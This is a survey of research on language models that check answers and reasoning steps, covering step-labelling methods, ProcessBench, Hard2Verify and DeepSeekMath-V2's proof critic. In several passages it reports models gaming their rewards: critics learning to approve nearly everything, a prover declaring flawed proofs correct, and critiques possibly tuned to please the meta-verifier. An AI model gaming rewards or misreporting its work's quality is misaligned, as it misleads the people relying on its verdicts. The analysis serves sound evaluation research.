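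A stronger critic helps more on some problems than on others. On problems of medium difficulty, the critics' balanced accuracy rose steadily with their ability to solve problems, but on hard mathematics problems it levelled off at around 0.65. Using a weaker solver can also help, because its errors are easier to catch. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B scored 10.3 percentage points higher than the smaller Gemma2-9B, but the gap was only 2.5 points after GPT-4o had filtered both models' answers.

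### Puzzles that a short program can check

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) tested whether answers that are easier for a computer program to check are also easier for a language model to check. If they are, critics should do best on puzzles with simple rules, so the paper tested GPT-4, a model from 2023, on such puzzles. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network so that no two linked points match. In Blocksworld, the player plans a series of moves to rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the words disguised.

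GPT-4 judged a mix of correct and incorrect solutions to each puzzle, and a program determined which were actually correct. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

| Puzzle | False acceptance | False rejection | Accuracy | Accuracy of rejecting everything | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% | 87.0% | 74.9% | 84.4% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% | 72.4% | 76.4% | 48.8% |
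| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% | 71.8% | 69.0% | 83.0% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% | 79.6% | 79.4% | 51.2% |

The published accuracy for Blocksworld doesn't match the error rates, which imply an accuracy of 82.4%. For graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, and its balanced accuracy was slightly worse than chance. Checking a colouring only requires comparing the colours at the two ends of each link, but GPT-4's critiques cited links that did not exist and gave points the wrong colours. In the Game of 24, it sometimes calculated that an expression equalled 24 and then marked the expression wrong.

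Such a critic makes answers worse when a model acts on its verdicts. GPT-4 coloured 16% of graphs correctly in one attempt, but only 2% when it could criticise and revise its answers for up to 15 rounds. With a program as the critic, GPT-4 reached 38% when told only that its answer was wrong and 37% when told the first error. It reached 44% when it got no feedback and the program picked a correct colouring from 25 fresh attempts. The accuracy of the verdict mattered much more than the advice given with it.

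Stechly and colleagues argue that if a language model works by approximate retrieval, which roughly means recalling something similar from its training, the formal difficulty of a task should be largely irrelevant to it. This was a reasonable reading of GPT-4's results, but newer models check plans far better. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) asked two models whether plans from a standard planning benchmark were valid. GPT-4o was right 80.4% of the time and rejected about a third of the valid plans. GPT-5, a reasoning model set to low effort, was right 99.6% of the time. It did worse when it translated each plan into a formal description for a program to check. About 7% of its translations were unusable, and the verdicts on the rest were 95.9% accurate.

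GPT-5's success doesn't show whether checking is easier than solving, because models have also become much better at making plans. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) compares recent models with the best specialised planning programs, and counts a plan as a success only if a mechanical checker passes it. Ramani and colleagues also tested only planning. For puzzles with constraints, the closest evidence on reasoning models is the high gain Lu and colleagues found for sudoku and 3SAT.

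Good results on short plans may not carry over to long ones. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) study whether transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, can judge long plans after training on short ones. In some planning problems, an action is allowed only if it changes something. For example, nobody may put a red ball in a bag that already has one. A transformer can then tell whether the bag has a red ball by counting how many times one was put in and taken out, and allowing for whether one was there at the start. Sarrof and colleagues prove that a transformer can learn to check such plans at any length.

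If the plan may also include actions that change nothing, the counts are no longer enough to check it, and the network has to find the last action that affected the ball. For some problems of this kind, the theory predicts that transformers will not learn a check that works on longer plans, although a program can check both kinds with the same simple loop. The theory covers networks that give a verdict directly, so a reasoning model that writes down the state after every action may avoid this limitation.

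### Critique-Resilient Benchmarking

Marro and colleagues wanted to rank models on questions that people can no longer reliably answer or grade, so their test replaces correctness with a weaker property. An answer is critique-resilient, relative to a set of critics and a verifier with a fixed budget, if no critic in the set produces a valid claim that the answer is incorrect or too obscure to check. An answer that skips a crucial step can therefore fail for obscurity even if its conclusion is right.

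The researchers used eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to leading models of late 2025 such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus. Each model wrote one question and its solution in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for a total of 352 questions. The other models then looked for errors in the solution and faults in the question, and a single upheld criticism was enough to remove the question. A model had up to five attempts to write a valid question. The four strongest models succeeded in every area, while GPT-3.5 succeeded in only 8.

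Every other model then tried to answer each valid question. The model that wrote the question acted as the critic and either accepted each answer or alleged an error. The critic and the answering model could debate an allegation for up to five turns each, and the six models not involved then voted on it. A unanimous vote settled the dispute, and a person decided if the vote was split.

In one dispute, an answer about operators on a Hilbert space gave the formula for the Hilbert–Schmidt norm but called it the trace norm, which is a different measure of an operator's size. The critic pointed this out and the answering model conceded. Five of the six judges upheld the criticism. The sixth, GPT-3.5, wrote that the criticism was valid but voted against it.

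The valid questions produced 1,897 results. The model gave no answer in 78 of them. Critics accepted 1,201 answers and challenged the other 618, and the final results imply that about 96% of the challenges succeeded. Only 44 disputes about answers went to human adjudicators, who had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science and could use any tool, including language models. The resulting ranking of the models as solvers agreed fairly well with their scores on three mathematics competitions, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.85.

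Marro and colleagues then tested whether criticising is easier than answering. They had no answer key, so they used a stronger model, GPT-5.4-high, as the judge. It rated between 16% and 99% of each model's answers as correct, and agreed with between 88% and 96% of each model's verdicts on critiques. GPT-3.5 did worst at answering, with 15.7% of its answers rated correct, but GPT-5.4-high agreed with 95.3% of its verdicts on critiques. Marro and colleagues conclude that catching errors is substantially easier than avoiding them.

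The figures don't support so strong a conclusion. A model has almost no chance of guessing the answer to an open mathematics question, but it can get a yes-or-no verdict right by luck, and it can do very well if nearly all the cases have the same true verdict. That seems to have happened here. The researchers also report F1, a measure that leaves out the cases where the model and GPT-5.4-high both gave the negative verdict. If there are no such cases, F1 follows from the agreement rate *A*:

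F1 = 2*A* / (1 + *A*)

For GPT-3.5 this gives 2 × 0.953 / 1.953 = 0.976, which is the published F1. The other seven models' scores fit the formula to within 0.002. So the models correctly gave the negative verdict in hardly any cases, and a program that always gave the positive verdict would have scored about as well or better. The models may still have judged the critiques with skill, but this test can't show it. GPT-5.4-high may also share some of the other models' mistakes.

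The evidence that weak models can replace human adjudicators has a similar flaw. When each of the eight models took over the human decisions, the ranking of solvers barely changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.98. But people had decided only 44 of the 1,897 results (2.3%), so changing those decisions could hardly have reordered eight models whose abilities differed so widely.

The judge models usually agreed with the human decisions, but their instructions were to treat a concession by the answering model as confirmation of the criticism. A weak judge could therefore rule correctly by noticing the concession, without following the mathematics. An answering model that conceded too easily would also have correct answers judged wrong.

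### One alleged error and a whole answer

The claim that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n* is false, but a critic that tries only the first forty values, 0 to 39, will find nothing wrong. If another critic proposes *n* = 40, anyone can confirm that the result is 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Checking this objection takes one calculation and is much easier than judging the whole claim, which would require ruling out every possible counterexample.

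Krumdick and colleagues found that critics grade badly on questions they answer incorrectly themselves. This is compatible with the case for witnesses, because those critics had to judge a whole response and nobody had pointed to a possible error. Zhou and colleagues found that critics in this position often solve the problem again, so mistakes in their own solutions carry over into their verdicts. A model that judges one alleged error has a smaller task and may not need a solution at all.

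Graph colouring shows how checking a claimed error separately could help. Many of GPT-4's objections to correct colourings depended on links that weren't in the graph. Looking for the link in the graph's list of links would have been enough to dismiss such an objection, and is easier than checking the whole colouring. It would not have caught errors that GPT-4 failed to mention.

A fair test of this smaller task would give models a balanced mix of real and invented errors, on problems they can't solve. Marro and colleagues' data come close to including such problems, at least for the weaker models, but seem to contain too few invented errors.

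### What survival is worth

If two answers to the same question contradict each other and both have survived criticism, the criticism has missed at least one wrong answer. Marro and colleagues had GPT-5.4-high look for such contradictions, and it found them in 160 of 3,779 pairs of answers (4.2%). Most involved weaker models. GPT-3.5's surviving answers contradicted those of each of the four strongest models in 9 of 62 cases. If the stronger models were right, about one in seven of GPT-3.5's surviving answers was wrong. Among the four strongest models, the rate never exceeded 0.4%. These models may have made few errors that survived criticism, or they may have made the same errors, which this comparison can't detect.

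An answer's survival is stronger evidence that it is correct when the critic catches more errors. If the critic rejects a share *d* of wrong answers and no correct ones, the factor *a*/*f* by which an acceptance multiplies the odds of being correct is 1/(1 − *d*). The Qwen2.5-72B critic in Zhou and colleagues' study rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers, which gives a factor of 3.1. If half of the answers were correct before the check, 76% of the accepted answers would be correct. For the stronger solver, Qwen3-32B, *d* was 17%, which gives a factor of 1.2 and would raise the share of correct answers only from 50% to 55%.

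Marro and colleagues accept that better critics may find an error in an answer where today's critics found none. They suggest running the same questions again whenever stronger critics become available.

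## Labelling each step of a solution without human annotators

A solution with an invalid step is flawed even if its final answer is right. For example, crossing out the two sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the method is invalid.

In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how often models reach a right answer through faulty reasoning. Experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics checked solutions from twelve open models. Among solutions with the right final answer, they found errors in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems (GSM8K) and 18.8% of those to competition problems (MATH). On two sets with many olympiad problems, they found errors in 32.2% (OlympiadBench) and 51.8% (Omni-MATH, the hardest set). The models date from 2024, and stronger ones probably make fewer such errors on the same problems.

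To build a process reward model, which scores each step, developers usually take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a number *r* between 0 and 1. The model reads the problem and the solution so far, and *r* is its estimate that the latest step is correct. Each step in the training data has a label *y*, which is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, and training minimises

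loss = −[*y* log *r* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *r*)]

If 70% of a group of steps that the model cannot distinguish have the label 1, a score of 0.7 minimises the average loss on them. The model therefore learns to predict the labels that the labeller would assign, including its systematic mistakes.

### The first wrong step

One problem in ProcessBench asks for the whole number *n* between 0 and 180 for which cos *n*° = cos 568°. A model correctly reduced 568° to 208°. It then used the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is false because the sign should change, and got cos(−28°). Next it correctly wrote that cos(−28°) = cos 28°, but the answer to the problem is 152.

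It is hard to say whether the last of these steps is correct. It states a fact and follows from the step before, but it comes after an error. Zheng and colleagues avoid the question by asking the critic either to name the first wrong step or to conclude that every step is correct.

The benchmark has 3,400 solutions and scores critics with a measure it calls F1. This is the harmonic mean of two shares: the faulty solutions in which the critic names exactly the right step, and the sound solutions that it passes. If the shares are *e* and *c*, then

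F1 = 2*ec* / (*e* + *c*)

A critic that approves everything has *c* = 1 and *e* = 0, so it scores 0.

Even people with doctoral training found it hard to label the steps. They hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve the problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them the reference solutions. Three experts labelled each solution, and if three didn't agree, a fourth and then a fifth did too. The team discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three experts agreed. The human labels in ProcessBench therefore depend partly on an answer key and exclude the most disputable cases.

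In 2023 Lightman and colleagues built the first large set of step labels, PRM800K, by hiring annotators to mark the steps of model-written solutions to problems from MATH. A model trained on these labels was better at choosing among solutions than one trained only on final answers. Researchers still compare automatic labels with PRM800K, but human annotation costs too much to repeat for every new subject and level of difficulty.

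### Monte Carlo step labels

Math-Shepherd, a method that Wang and colleagues published in 2024, replaces the annotator with repeated sampling. A model receives the solution up to and including step *t* and finishes it *K* times. A program then compares each final answer with the known answer *a*\*:

soft label = (number of continuations that reach *a*\*) / *K*

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches *a*\*, and 0 otherwise

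Nobody has to read the step, but both formulas contain *a*\*, so every training problem needs a known correct answer. The method also needs a final answer that a program can compare with *a*\*, which a proof usually doesn't have.

Suppose the problem is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 20, and the first step of a solution is "the numbers form ten pairs, each adding up to 20". This is false, since 1 + 20 = 21. The model continues from this step eight times. In six continuations it corrects the mistake and reaches 210, and in the other two it reaches 200. The soft label is 6/8 = 0.75 and the hard label is 1, so the training data will contain a false step labelled as correct.

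Now suppose the first step of a solution to a very hard olympiad problem is sound, but the model can't finish the problem from there. All eight continuations fail, so both labels are 0.

Sampling more continuations doesn't make either the hard or the soft label a reliable sign of whether a step is correct. If the model recovers from a false step 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. With 64 continuations it is 99.9%, so the hard label is almost certain to be wrong. More sampling does help when a step is sound but the model succeeds from it only 5% of the time. Going from eight to 64 continuations then cuts the chance of a hard label of 0 from 66% to 4%. With more samples, the soft label approaches the model's true success rate from a step, which doesn't show whether the step is correct.

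*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey by Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), distinguishes a step's validity (it contains no error) from its utility (it helps to reach the right answer). Neither implies the other. Monte Carlo labels measure utility, while the annotators of PRM800K and ProcessBench judged validity.

### Human, Monte Carlo and critic labels compared

A language model acting as a critic can also label the steps directly. It reads the solution and decides whether each step is correct, and its verdicts become the training labels. This requires no annotator or answer key, but any incorrect step the critic misses goes into the training data labelled as correct.

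Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared all of these sources in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. The team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on four sets of labels and tested each version on ProcessBench. Two sets had Monte Carlo labels: the public Math-Shepherd data and a larger set the team made with eight continuations per step. For the third set, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct acted as the critic and labelled the 860,000 solutions from the team's Monte Carlo set. The fourth was PRM800K, which has human labels.

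| Source of labels | Solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen team) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Critic | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Human labels gave the highest average score with the least data. The comparison between the critic's labels and the team's own Monte Carlo labels is more direct, because both sets covered the same solutions. Monte Carlo labels did better on grade-school problems, where the sampling model can usually finish a sound solution. On Omni-MATH, the critic's labels gave nearly twice the score of the Monte Carlo labels.

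The two shares behind the F1 scores suggest why. On Omni-MATH, the model trained on the team's Monte Carlo labels passed only 54% of the sound solutions, while the model trained on critic labels passed 95%. A model trained on many sound steps labelled 0 on hard problems would be expected to raise such false alarms. The model trained on critic labels did poorly on the faulty solutions, finding the first error in only 22% of them, though the Monte Carlo model found it in even fewer (12%).

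The critic that supplied the labels scored 61.2 on ProcessBench, well above the 46.5 of the model trained on those labels. It also beat the model trained on human labels, although it was about ten times larger. Someone who can run the larger critic may therefore get better results by using it directly than by training a small model on its labels.

The ranking changed when Zhang and colleagues used the models to choose the best of eight solutions and scored only the final answers. Averaged over seven tests, the model trained on the team's Monte Carlo labels came first with 65.9%, while the one trained on human labels scored 64.9%. Taking the most common of the eight answers did better than any of the models, with 66.2%.

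This test can't reward a model for rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through a false step. Some process reward models seem to have ended up judging the final answer. In four of the released models the team examined, including Math-Shepherd's, the last step received the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. ProcessBench contains 259 Omni-MATH solutions with a right answer and a false step, the cases step checking is supposed to catch. The model trained on Math-Shepherd's data found the error in 3 of them, and the one trained on human labels found it in 73.

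### Keeping the labels on which two methods agree

Consensus filtering keeps a solution for training only if the Monte Carlo labels and the critic place the first error at the same step. This could make the remaining labels more accurate. Suppose each method labels a step correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 64% of steps and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%, and 94% of the agreed labels are right. The gain is smaller if the methods often make mistakes on the same steps. Their mistakes should overlap less than those of two similar critics, because Monte Carlo errors come from what happens after a step, while a critic's errors come from misinterpreting the step itself. But both methods are less accurate on hard problems, so filtering may leave mostly easy ones.

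When Zhang and colleagues filtered their 860,000 solutions this way, about 40% remained. A model trained on the remaining solutions did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the critic labels. Filtering therefore made up for the faults of the Monte Carlo labels, but its only advantage over the critic labels in this experiment was that training needed less data. Filtering also requires an answer key, which the critic alone doesn't need.

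The team then filtered a larger set of 3 million solutions down to 1.5 million. Hard and soft labels gave about the same results before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. A soft label of 0.25 on a sound step teaches the model that the step is probably wrong, and this harm showed once the noisier labels were removed. Requiring more successful continuations to count a step as correct also made results worse. The team's released models, trained with hard labels and filtering, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. The smaller model found the error in 145 of the 259 solutions that had a right answer but contained a false step.

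### How well Monte Carlo labels match human ones

The Qwen experiments tested labels indirectly, by training models on them. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares hard Monte Carlo labels directly with the human labels in PRM800K's test set. Across seven models used to write the continuations, the labels matched the human ones on 61% to 67% of steps. Stronger models did no better. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 63%, while a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model reached nearly 66%. A stronger model finishes more of the sound solutions, but it also recovers from more of the false steps, which are then labelled correct.

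Xie and colleagues tried to remove the recoveries by having a language model check whether each successful continuation explicitly corrected the step in question. They counted those that did as failures. In the example of adding 1 to 20, this would turn all six successes for the first step into failures and give that false step a label of 0. Agreement with the human labels rose, but only to between 67% and 71%.

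The correction doesn't fix the labels of sound steps that the model can't continue to a correct answer. To fix those, the team trained a process reward model, replaced labels that differed sharply from its scores with those scores, and trained again. On ProcessBench, F1 rose from 30.4 with ordinary Monte Carlo labels to 44.3 after the recoveries were removed and 57.4 after retraining. However, relabelling can replace a correct label with a confidently wrong score.

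*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) instead adjusts the soft label for the difficulty of the problem. It estimates how often the model solves the problem from scratch, divides the soft label by that rate, and caps the result at 1. If the model solves a problem 25% of the time both from scratch and after a certain step, the step has done no harm, and its label rises from 0.25 to 1. The team applies this adjustment near the apparent first error, where labels are least certain, and leaves out problems that the model rarely solves, because their rates are too low to be useful. With this and other changes, F1 on ProcessBench rose from 19.9 to 59.1, slightly above the Qwen team's result with human labels. A 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the continuations, but the method still relied on 7,500 problems with known answers.

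Labels that people have checked still seem to matter. A model trained on pseudo-labels instead of step annotations scored very low on ProcessBench in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), which concluded that step annotations remain particularly important for locating errors.

### Training critics that reason about each step

The models described so far give a score with no reasons. In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a critic that writes out its reasoning about a step before giving a verdict.

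Labelling each step first requires deciding what counts as a step. Splitting a solution at blank lines often separates an equation from the sentence that introduces it, so the solving model was taught to divide its work into larger pieces that each serve one purpose. This gives the critic something complete to judge and leaves fewer pieces to label.

Labels based on continuations can also take into account whether a piece improved the chance of success. A piece that raises the chance of success from 10% to 50% and one that lowers it from 60% to 55% both get a hard label of 1, because some continuations succeed after each. One of StepWiser's alternatives divides the chance after the piece by the chance before it, which gives ratios of 5 and 0.92, so a threshold of 1 separates the two pieces. This measures progress more closely, but a valid step can still reduce the chance of success, for example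 by taking a correct but longer route.

During reinforcement learning, the critic gets a reward of 1 when its verdict matches the label and 0 when it doesn't. With one solving model, 70.2% of the hard labels were "correct", and in early experiments critics learned to approve nearly everything. Xiong and colleagues fixed this by training on equal numbers of correct and wrong pieces, and report that the resulting critic judged steps better than models trained to output only a label. No person labelled the steps, but training required an answer key for every problem to determine which continuations had succeeded, though the finished critic doesn't need one.

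Self-play is another way to avoid step annotation. *SPC* (Self-Play Critic) starts with two copies of the same model. One, the "sneaky generator", writes a wrong step meant to be hard to spot, and the other, the critic, tries to detect it. The winner gets a positive reward and the loser a negative one, so the errors should become subtler as the critic improves. During training, the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. These figures are plain accuracy, so they aren't comparable with the F1 scores above.

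The game replaces manual step labels, but it still requires knowing that the generator's step is wrong. Otherwise the generator could win by writing a correct step, which a good critic would accept. One way to check is to continue the solution from that step and compare the final answers with an answer key, but this needs the same ground truth as StepWiser. The alternative is to trust that the generator made an error because it was instructed to. The errors are also meant to deceive, so they may differ from those a model makes while solving a problem.

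### Scores on ProcessBench and Hard2Verify

The solutions in ProcessBench come from models that are now far behind the best. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from 80 recent olympiad-level problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions with a total of 1,860 steps. Mathematicians who had the official solutions spent more than 500 hours labelling the steps. They marked 42% wrong, including any that made a claim without enough justification or relied on an earlier mistake.

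The table gives F1 for finding the first wrong step. A dash means that the sources give no score.

| Critic | How it works | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Prompted reasoning model | 87.9 | – |
| GPT-5 | Prompted reasoning model | – | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Prompted reasoning model | – | 60.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Process reward model | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| GPRM-14B | Process reward model that writes reasons | 75.8 | – |
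| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 73.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Prompted model | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Prompted model | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 42.1 | 8.4 |

Every critic tested on both benchmarks scored much lower on Hard2Verify. Its problems are harder, its solvers are stronger and its grading is stricter, and the scores don't show how much each of these matters. The larger Qwen model's 37.3 is poor but well above chance. A critic that marked half the solutions correct and picked a step at random in the others would score about 10, because it would have to pick the right step out of about nine. Pandit and colleagues describe the process reward models' results as well below random guessing, but they take chance to be 50, which fits a yes-or-no guess rather than a choice among steps.

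Weaker critics fail mainly because they approve almost everything. Llama's F1 and balanced accuracy together imply that it passed about 98% of the sound solutions but found the first error in only about 1% of the faulty ones. Seed-OSS-36B, a stronger open model, often accepted claims with too little support. In one solution, Gemini stated that an equation held for every input but proved it for only one value, and Seed-OSS passed the step.

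Critics improved when they reasoned for longer. On the task of judging every step, gpt-oss-120B's F1 score rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference.

Pandit and colleagues also conclude that checking was easier than solving for the three models that wrote the solutions. On most problems, the share of steps a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. This is a low bar, because a model that approved every step would be right about exactly the correct steps, making the two shares equal. To do better, a model only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones. The result is evidence of some ability to find errors, but it doesn't measure how much easier checking is.

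Newer critics find most of the errors but raise more false alarms. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, ran GPT-5.4 mini eight times on each Hard2Verify solution and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it. This caught about 90% of the wrong steps. A version that first rewrote each proof as separate lemmas caught about as many, with fewer false alarms. Counting every flag finds at least as many errors as a majority vote, which discards any error that only one run flags. These figures are not F1 scores for the first error, so they can't be used to measure GPT-5.4 mini's improvement over GPT-5.

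Small models remain weak on Hard2Verify. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) changed the internal activations of Qwen3-8B to control how strict it was, and reached an F1 of 33.4. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), the recent process reward model in the table, has so far gained mostly by getting more out of small models. When judging a step, it also reads the later steps and its own earlier verdicts. It put the first error in the wrong place in 15.7% of cases, down from 37.6% without reading ahead, largely because it stopped penalising detours that proved useful later in the solution. It was trained on analyses written by a stronger model, deliberately inserted errors and difficult examples from PRM800K, so it still relied partly on human step labels. Even so, it scored lower than o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024 that had only been given instructions.

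### Correct steps and steps that changed the answer

A critic that judges every step correctly still may not know which steps led the model to its answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether language models can pick these out. They measured a step's importance by its advantage:

advantage = *P*(same final answer, continuing after the step) − *P*(same final answer, continuing from just before it)

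The final answer is the one the model originally gave, whether right or wrong. The team used 50 continuations to estimate each probability of reaching that answer, and called a step consequential if it very probably changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. About 2% of steps in the solutions used for the main test were consequential.

In one solution to a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. This had no effect on the probability of its final answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. That step uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%. Both steps look like routine self-checking, and it isn't obvious from their wording that only the second mattered.

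A step can be correct, and even necessary to the argument, without being consequential, because the advantage compares the step with what the model would otherwise have written, not with leaving the step out. Suppose a solution needs the product 7 × 8 and one step gives it as 56. If the model would have worked this out correctly in every continuation anyway, the probability of the final answer is the same before and after the step, so the advantage is zero. The outcome is often settled early. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-1.7B was already likely, from the first step onwards, to reach the right answer in 61% of its responses.

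Language models were poor at finding the consequential steps. Du and colleagues scored them on how well they ranked these steps above the others, and estimated the maximum score possible given the noise in the measurements. The best model without special training, Qwen3.6-27B, scored a ninth of this maximum on one set of problems and a sixth on another. Critics trained for the task reached about half the maximum when the final answer was wrong, but only 10–20% when it was right. Part of this difference may come from an easy clue, since the models that wrote the solutions often made up a wrong answer in the last step. The main tests used solutions from a small model, so the figures may differ for larger ones.

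The finding also bears on labels like StepWiser's, which depend on how much a step changes the chance of success. When Du and colleagues measured a step's importance by its effect on the chance of reaching a correct answer, rather than the same answer, judges and trained critics did even worse. A critic can check whether 7 × 8 is 56 by reading the step, but how much the step helped depends on what the model would have written without it, and much of that can't be learned from the text.

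## Training a critic of proofs and checking its reasons

A proof usually has no final number to compare with an answer key, so Monte Carlo step labels rarely work. The critic has to judge the argument itself, and it may reach the right verdict for a false reason.

Suppose a model has to prove that if *n*² is even, then *n* is even. It writes that an even *n* equals 2*k* for some whole number *k*, so *n*² = 4*k*², which is even. This proves the converse, so a critic should reject it. A critic that rejects it by claiming that 4*k*² might be odd reaches the right verdict for a false reason. Anyone who followed that critique would rewrite a correct step and leave the real mistake in place.

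### Rewarding the verdict, then the reasons

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model as a critic of proofs. They collected 17,503 problems from a website for competition mathematics, had a language model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a random sample of the proofs. The mathematicians gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap.

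The critic reads a problem and a proof, with no reference solution, and writes a critique that ends in a score. Shao and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with high rewards more likely. If *s* is the expert's score and *s*′ is the critic's, then

score reward = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

If the expert scored a proof 0, the critic gets a reward of 1 for scoring it 0, 0.5 for scoring it 0.5, and 0 for scoring it 1. A critique in the wrong format gets a reward of 0.

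The formula ignores the reasons in the critique. In the example above, the critic earns the full reward for a score of 0 whether it notices that the proof is of the converse or claims that 4*k*² might be odd.

The solution was meta-verification, which means checking whether the errors a critic reports exist and justify its verdict. Experts scored a set of critiques: 0 if every reported error was unfounded, 0.5 if only some were, and 1 if all were real and the proof's score matched them. The researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these scores, and then trained the critic with the product

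reward = format reward × score reward × meta-verification score

Now the right score earns nothing if all the errors behind it are invented, and half the reward if only some are.

Meta-verification does not penalise a critic for missing an error, because the meta-verifier is told to treat a critique that reports no errors as reasonable, even if the proof has obvious ones. Only the score reward penalises the omission. If a proof has one minor error and should score 0.5, a critic that reports no errors and gives it 1 receives a score reward of 0.5 and a meta-verification score of 1, for a total reward of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A critic that correctly gives it 0.5 but reports only an invented error receives 1 × 0 = 0. On such proofs, a critic that can't identify the error therefore gets a higher reward for passing the proof than for inventing an error.

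Training the critic on reasons raised the average quality of its critiques from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training, without changing the accuracy of its scores. However, both quality figures come from the meta-verifier, and the critic had been trained to get high ratings from it, so some of the gain may come from critiques that the meta-verifier rates highly even though they are wrong.

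The critic then supplied rewards for a model that writes proofs. When this model had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the critic easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore set its reward, for correctly formatted responses, at

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment reward

where the self-assessment reward is again a score reward multiplied by a meta-verification score. A model that writes a fatally flawed proof and accurately explains what is wrong with it earns 0.24. If it calls the proof correct, it earns nothing.

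### Replacing the human labels

As the proofs improved, their errors became subtler and experts took longer to label them. Shao and colleagues therefore developed a rule for labeling proofs automatically. The critic writes *n* critiques of each new proof. For each critique that reports an error, the meta-verifier runs *m* checks, and the critique counts as valid if most of them confirm it. If at least *k* of the critiques that give the proof the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label. If no critique reports an error that the checks confirm, the label is 1. In all other cases the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

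Suppose *n* = 8 and *k* = 2, and the critiques give two scores of 0, one of 0.5 and five of 1. If the meta-verifier confirms both critiques that gave 0, the label is 0. If it confirms only one of the three critiques that report errors, the proof gets no automatic label. If it confirms none of the three, the label is 1.

The method assumes that judging one alleged error is easier than finding errors in a whole proof. It gives a proof a label of 0 or 0.5 only when the meta-verifier has confirmed specific errors. A label of 1 means only that the critic found no valid error, so if all *n* critiques miss a flaw, the next version of the critic trains on a flawed proof labelled as correct.

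Experts scored the first sets of proofs and critiques used in training. In the early rounds, they also labelled new proofs with the help of several of the critic's critiques. The automatic rule replaced all human labelling in the last two rounds. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they don't give a rate of agreement.

People graded only some of the published results.

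| Test | Problems | Result | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 6 | 5 solved | Mathematical experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 6 | 4 solved, partial credit on a fifth | Mathematical experts |
| Putnam 2024 (US and Canadian undergraduates) | 12 | 118 of 120 points | Mathematical experts |
| IMO-ProofBench | 60 | 61.9% on the harder half | The team's own experts |
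| Problems at the level of China's national school league | 91 | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category | DeepSeek's critic |
| Olympiad shortlist 2024 | 31 | Scores rose with repeated revision | DeepSeek's critic |

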